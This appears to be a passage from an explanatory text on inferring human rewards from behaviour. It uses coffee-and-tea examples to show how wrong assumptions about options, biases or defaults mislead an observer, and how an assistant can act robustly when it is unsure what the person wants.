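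Errors in the transitions have a similar effect when the reward depends on what happens next. Suppose winning a lottery is worth 990 and losing is worth −10. The average reward is 0 if the chance of winning is 1%, and 1 if it is 1.1%. With larger prizes and losses, a smaller error in the probability would have the same effect.

### Options that were not available

The observer may also be wrong about what the person could have chosen. Suppose coffee is worth 2 to the person, tea 1 and water 0, but the coffee has run out and the observer doesn't know. The person takes tea on 73% of mornings and water on the rest. The observer concludes that the person likes coffee least, although it is their favourite.

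This error grows as the observer sees more mornings. Because the observer has seen no coffee choices, the log-odds of tea over coffee are infinite unless the observer adds something to each count. A common correction is to add half a choice to each. The estimated advantage of tea is then 2.7 after ten mornings with seven cups of tea, and 7.3 after 1,000 mornings with 730 cups.

Leaving out a real option can be harmless. If the person chooses among all three drinks with β = 1, they take coffee 67% of the time, tea 24% and water 9%. An observer who doesn't know about the water and records only the other choices still finds log-odds of 1 between coffee and tea, because under the Boltzmann formula the ratio of two options' probabilities doesn't depend on what else is on offer.

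Freedman, Shah and Dragan classified such errors in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) and found that some kinds neither help nor harm on average, while others lead a robot to believe the opposite of what it should. An option can be missing because the person has forgotten it, cannot afford it or has never heard of it, and an observer cannot see any of these reasons from the list of drinks.

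### Biases that the observer invents

A wrong model can also make a sensible person look biased. Suppose someone is estimating how often an unfamiliar café's coffee is good. They start by treating every success rate as equally likely and update by Bayes' rule after each cup. After n cups, k of them good, their estimate is (k + 1)/(n + 2). The first good cup raises it from 1/2 to 2/3, a third of the way to 1. After ten good cups it is 11/12, and a bad eleventh cup lowers it to 11/13, only a thirteenth of the way to 0. This is correct reasoning, because each new cup matters less when there is more evidence before it.

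Psychologists often describe learning with a different model, Q-learning, in which each outcome moves the estimate a fixed share of the way towards that outcome. Suppose the observer allows one share for good outcomes and another for bad ones. Every good cup moved this person's estimate by at least a twelfth of the distance and the bad cup by only a thirteenth, so under the fitted model the person appears to discount bad news. The same kind of error was found in 2025, when a Q-learning model fitted to a Bayesian learner showed biases that the learner did not have.

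When inferring rewards, assuming a bias the person doesn't have is as harmful as overlooking one they do. If the person keeps returning to the café after the bad cup, the observer may attribute this to a refusal to learn and send them somewhere else. A test with ten bad cups followed by a good one could expose this mistake. The same model, fitted to the person's behaviour in that test, would imply that they discount good news, but a stable bias could not switch from discounting bad news to discounting good news.

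### What prediction can and cannot detect

An observer can check the added assumption by predicting choices not used for the estimate. This works if the model's predictions can turn out to be wrong. Skalse and Abate cite research by Orsini and colleagues, who found detectable differences between human data and data generated by the standard planners.

However, new data from the same situation cannot reveal that the observer ignored the default. The observer's model wrongly assigns the person a preference for tea, but it correctly predicts that they will take tea on 55% of future mornings. If someone changes the default to coffee, the model still predicts 55%, but the person takes tea on only 35% of mornings. About 50 mornings would usually be enough to notice the difference. A useful test therefore changes something that should not matter if the doubtful assumption is true.

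These tests can miss errors. A sign flip predicts correctly under every default, and the joint training discussed earlier gave good predictions in new environments from a nearly worthless reward. When a test reveals an error, it may not show which assumption to change. For example, the observer could explain the drop to 35% by a default effect or by a coincidental change in preference that week.

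Disagreement between sources of evidence is another warning sign. Suppose another person's choices suggest that tea is better by 0.2, and their answers to questions suggest that coffee is better by 0.5, each with a standard error of 0.1. The gap is about five times what sampling error alone would typically produce, so at least one of the models is probably wrong. The standard procedure of multiplying the two likelihoods gives a preference for coffee of 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.01 to 0.29. Both original estimates lie outside this interval, which is narrower than the interval from either source alone even though the sources conflict.

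Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) argue in *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* that an observer in this position should switch to a broader distribution over rewards. Their method has to balance caution against usefulness, because a distribution that includes every possibility gives no guidance.

### Acting on several possible rewards

An assistant can still act well without deciding which source is right. Suppose it accepts any preference from 0.5 in favour of coffee to 0.2 in favour of tea. The table shows the average loss per morning under four ways of serving drinks. The last column gives the loss if the range is wrong and tea is better by 2.

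| Rule | Coffee better by 0.5 | Tea better by 0.2 | Tea better by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always serve tea | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Always serve coffee | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Serve coffee on five mornings in seven, at random | 0.14 | 0.14 | 1.43 |
| Let the person choose, with no default | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Randomly serving coffee on five mornings in seven has the smallest worst-case loss within the range. An assistant that gave the two ends of the range equal probability and minimised its expected loss would always serve coffee. Both rules do badly if the true preference lies outside the range. Letting the person choose has a slightly larger worst-case loss within the range than the random rule. But if the person is Boltzmann-rational with β = 1, the loss never exceeds 0.28, however strong the preference is, because people with strong preferences rarely choose the wrong drink.

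A constant reward, which many methods fail to exclude, does not affect a decision based on worst-case regret. A reward with its sign flipped can change the decision, and the bound of Everitt and colleagues then limits how well any rule can do.

Skalse and Abate recommend examining inferred rewards carefully, combining IRL with other data, and planning with algorithms that allow for a wrong reward. An assistant can also look for an action that is close to the best available under every reward it considers possible. For the evening pill, it could give a reminder instead of handing over the pill. The reminder would give someone who wants the pill nearly all the benefit, and would only briefly annoy someone who doesn't. This assumes that the person, once reminded, does what they want.
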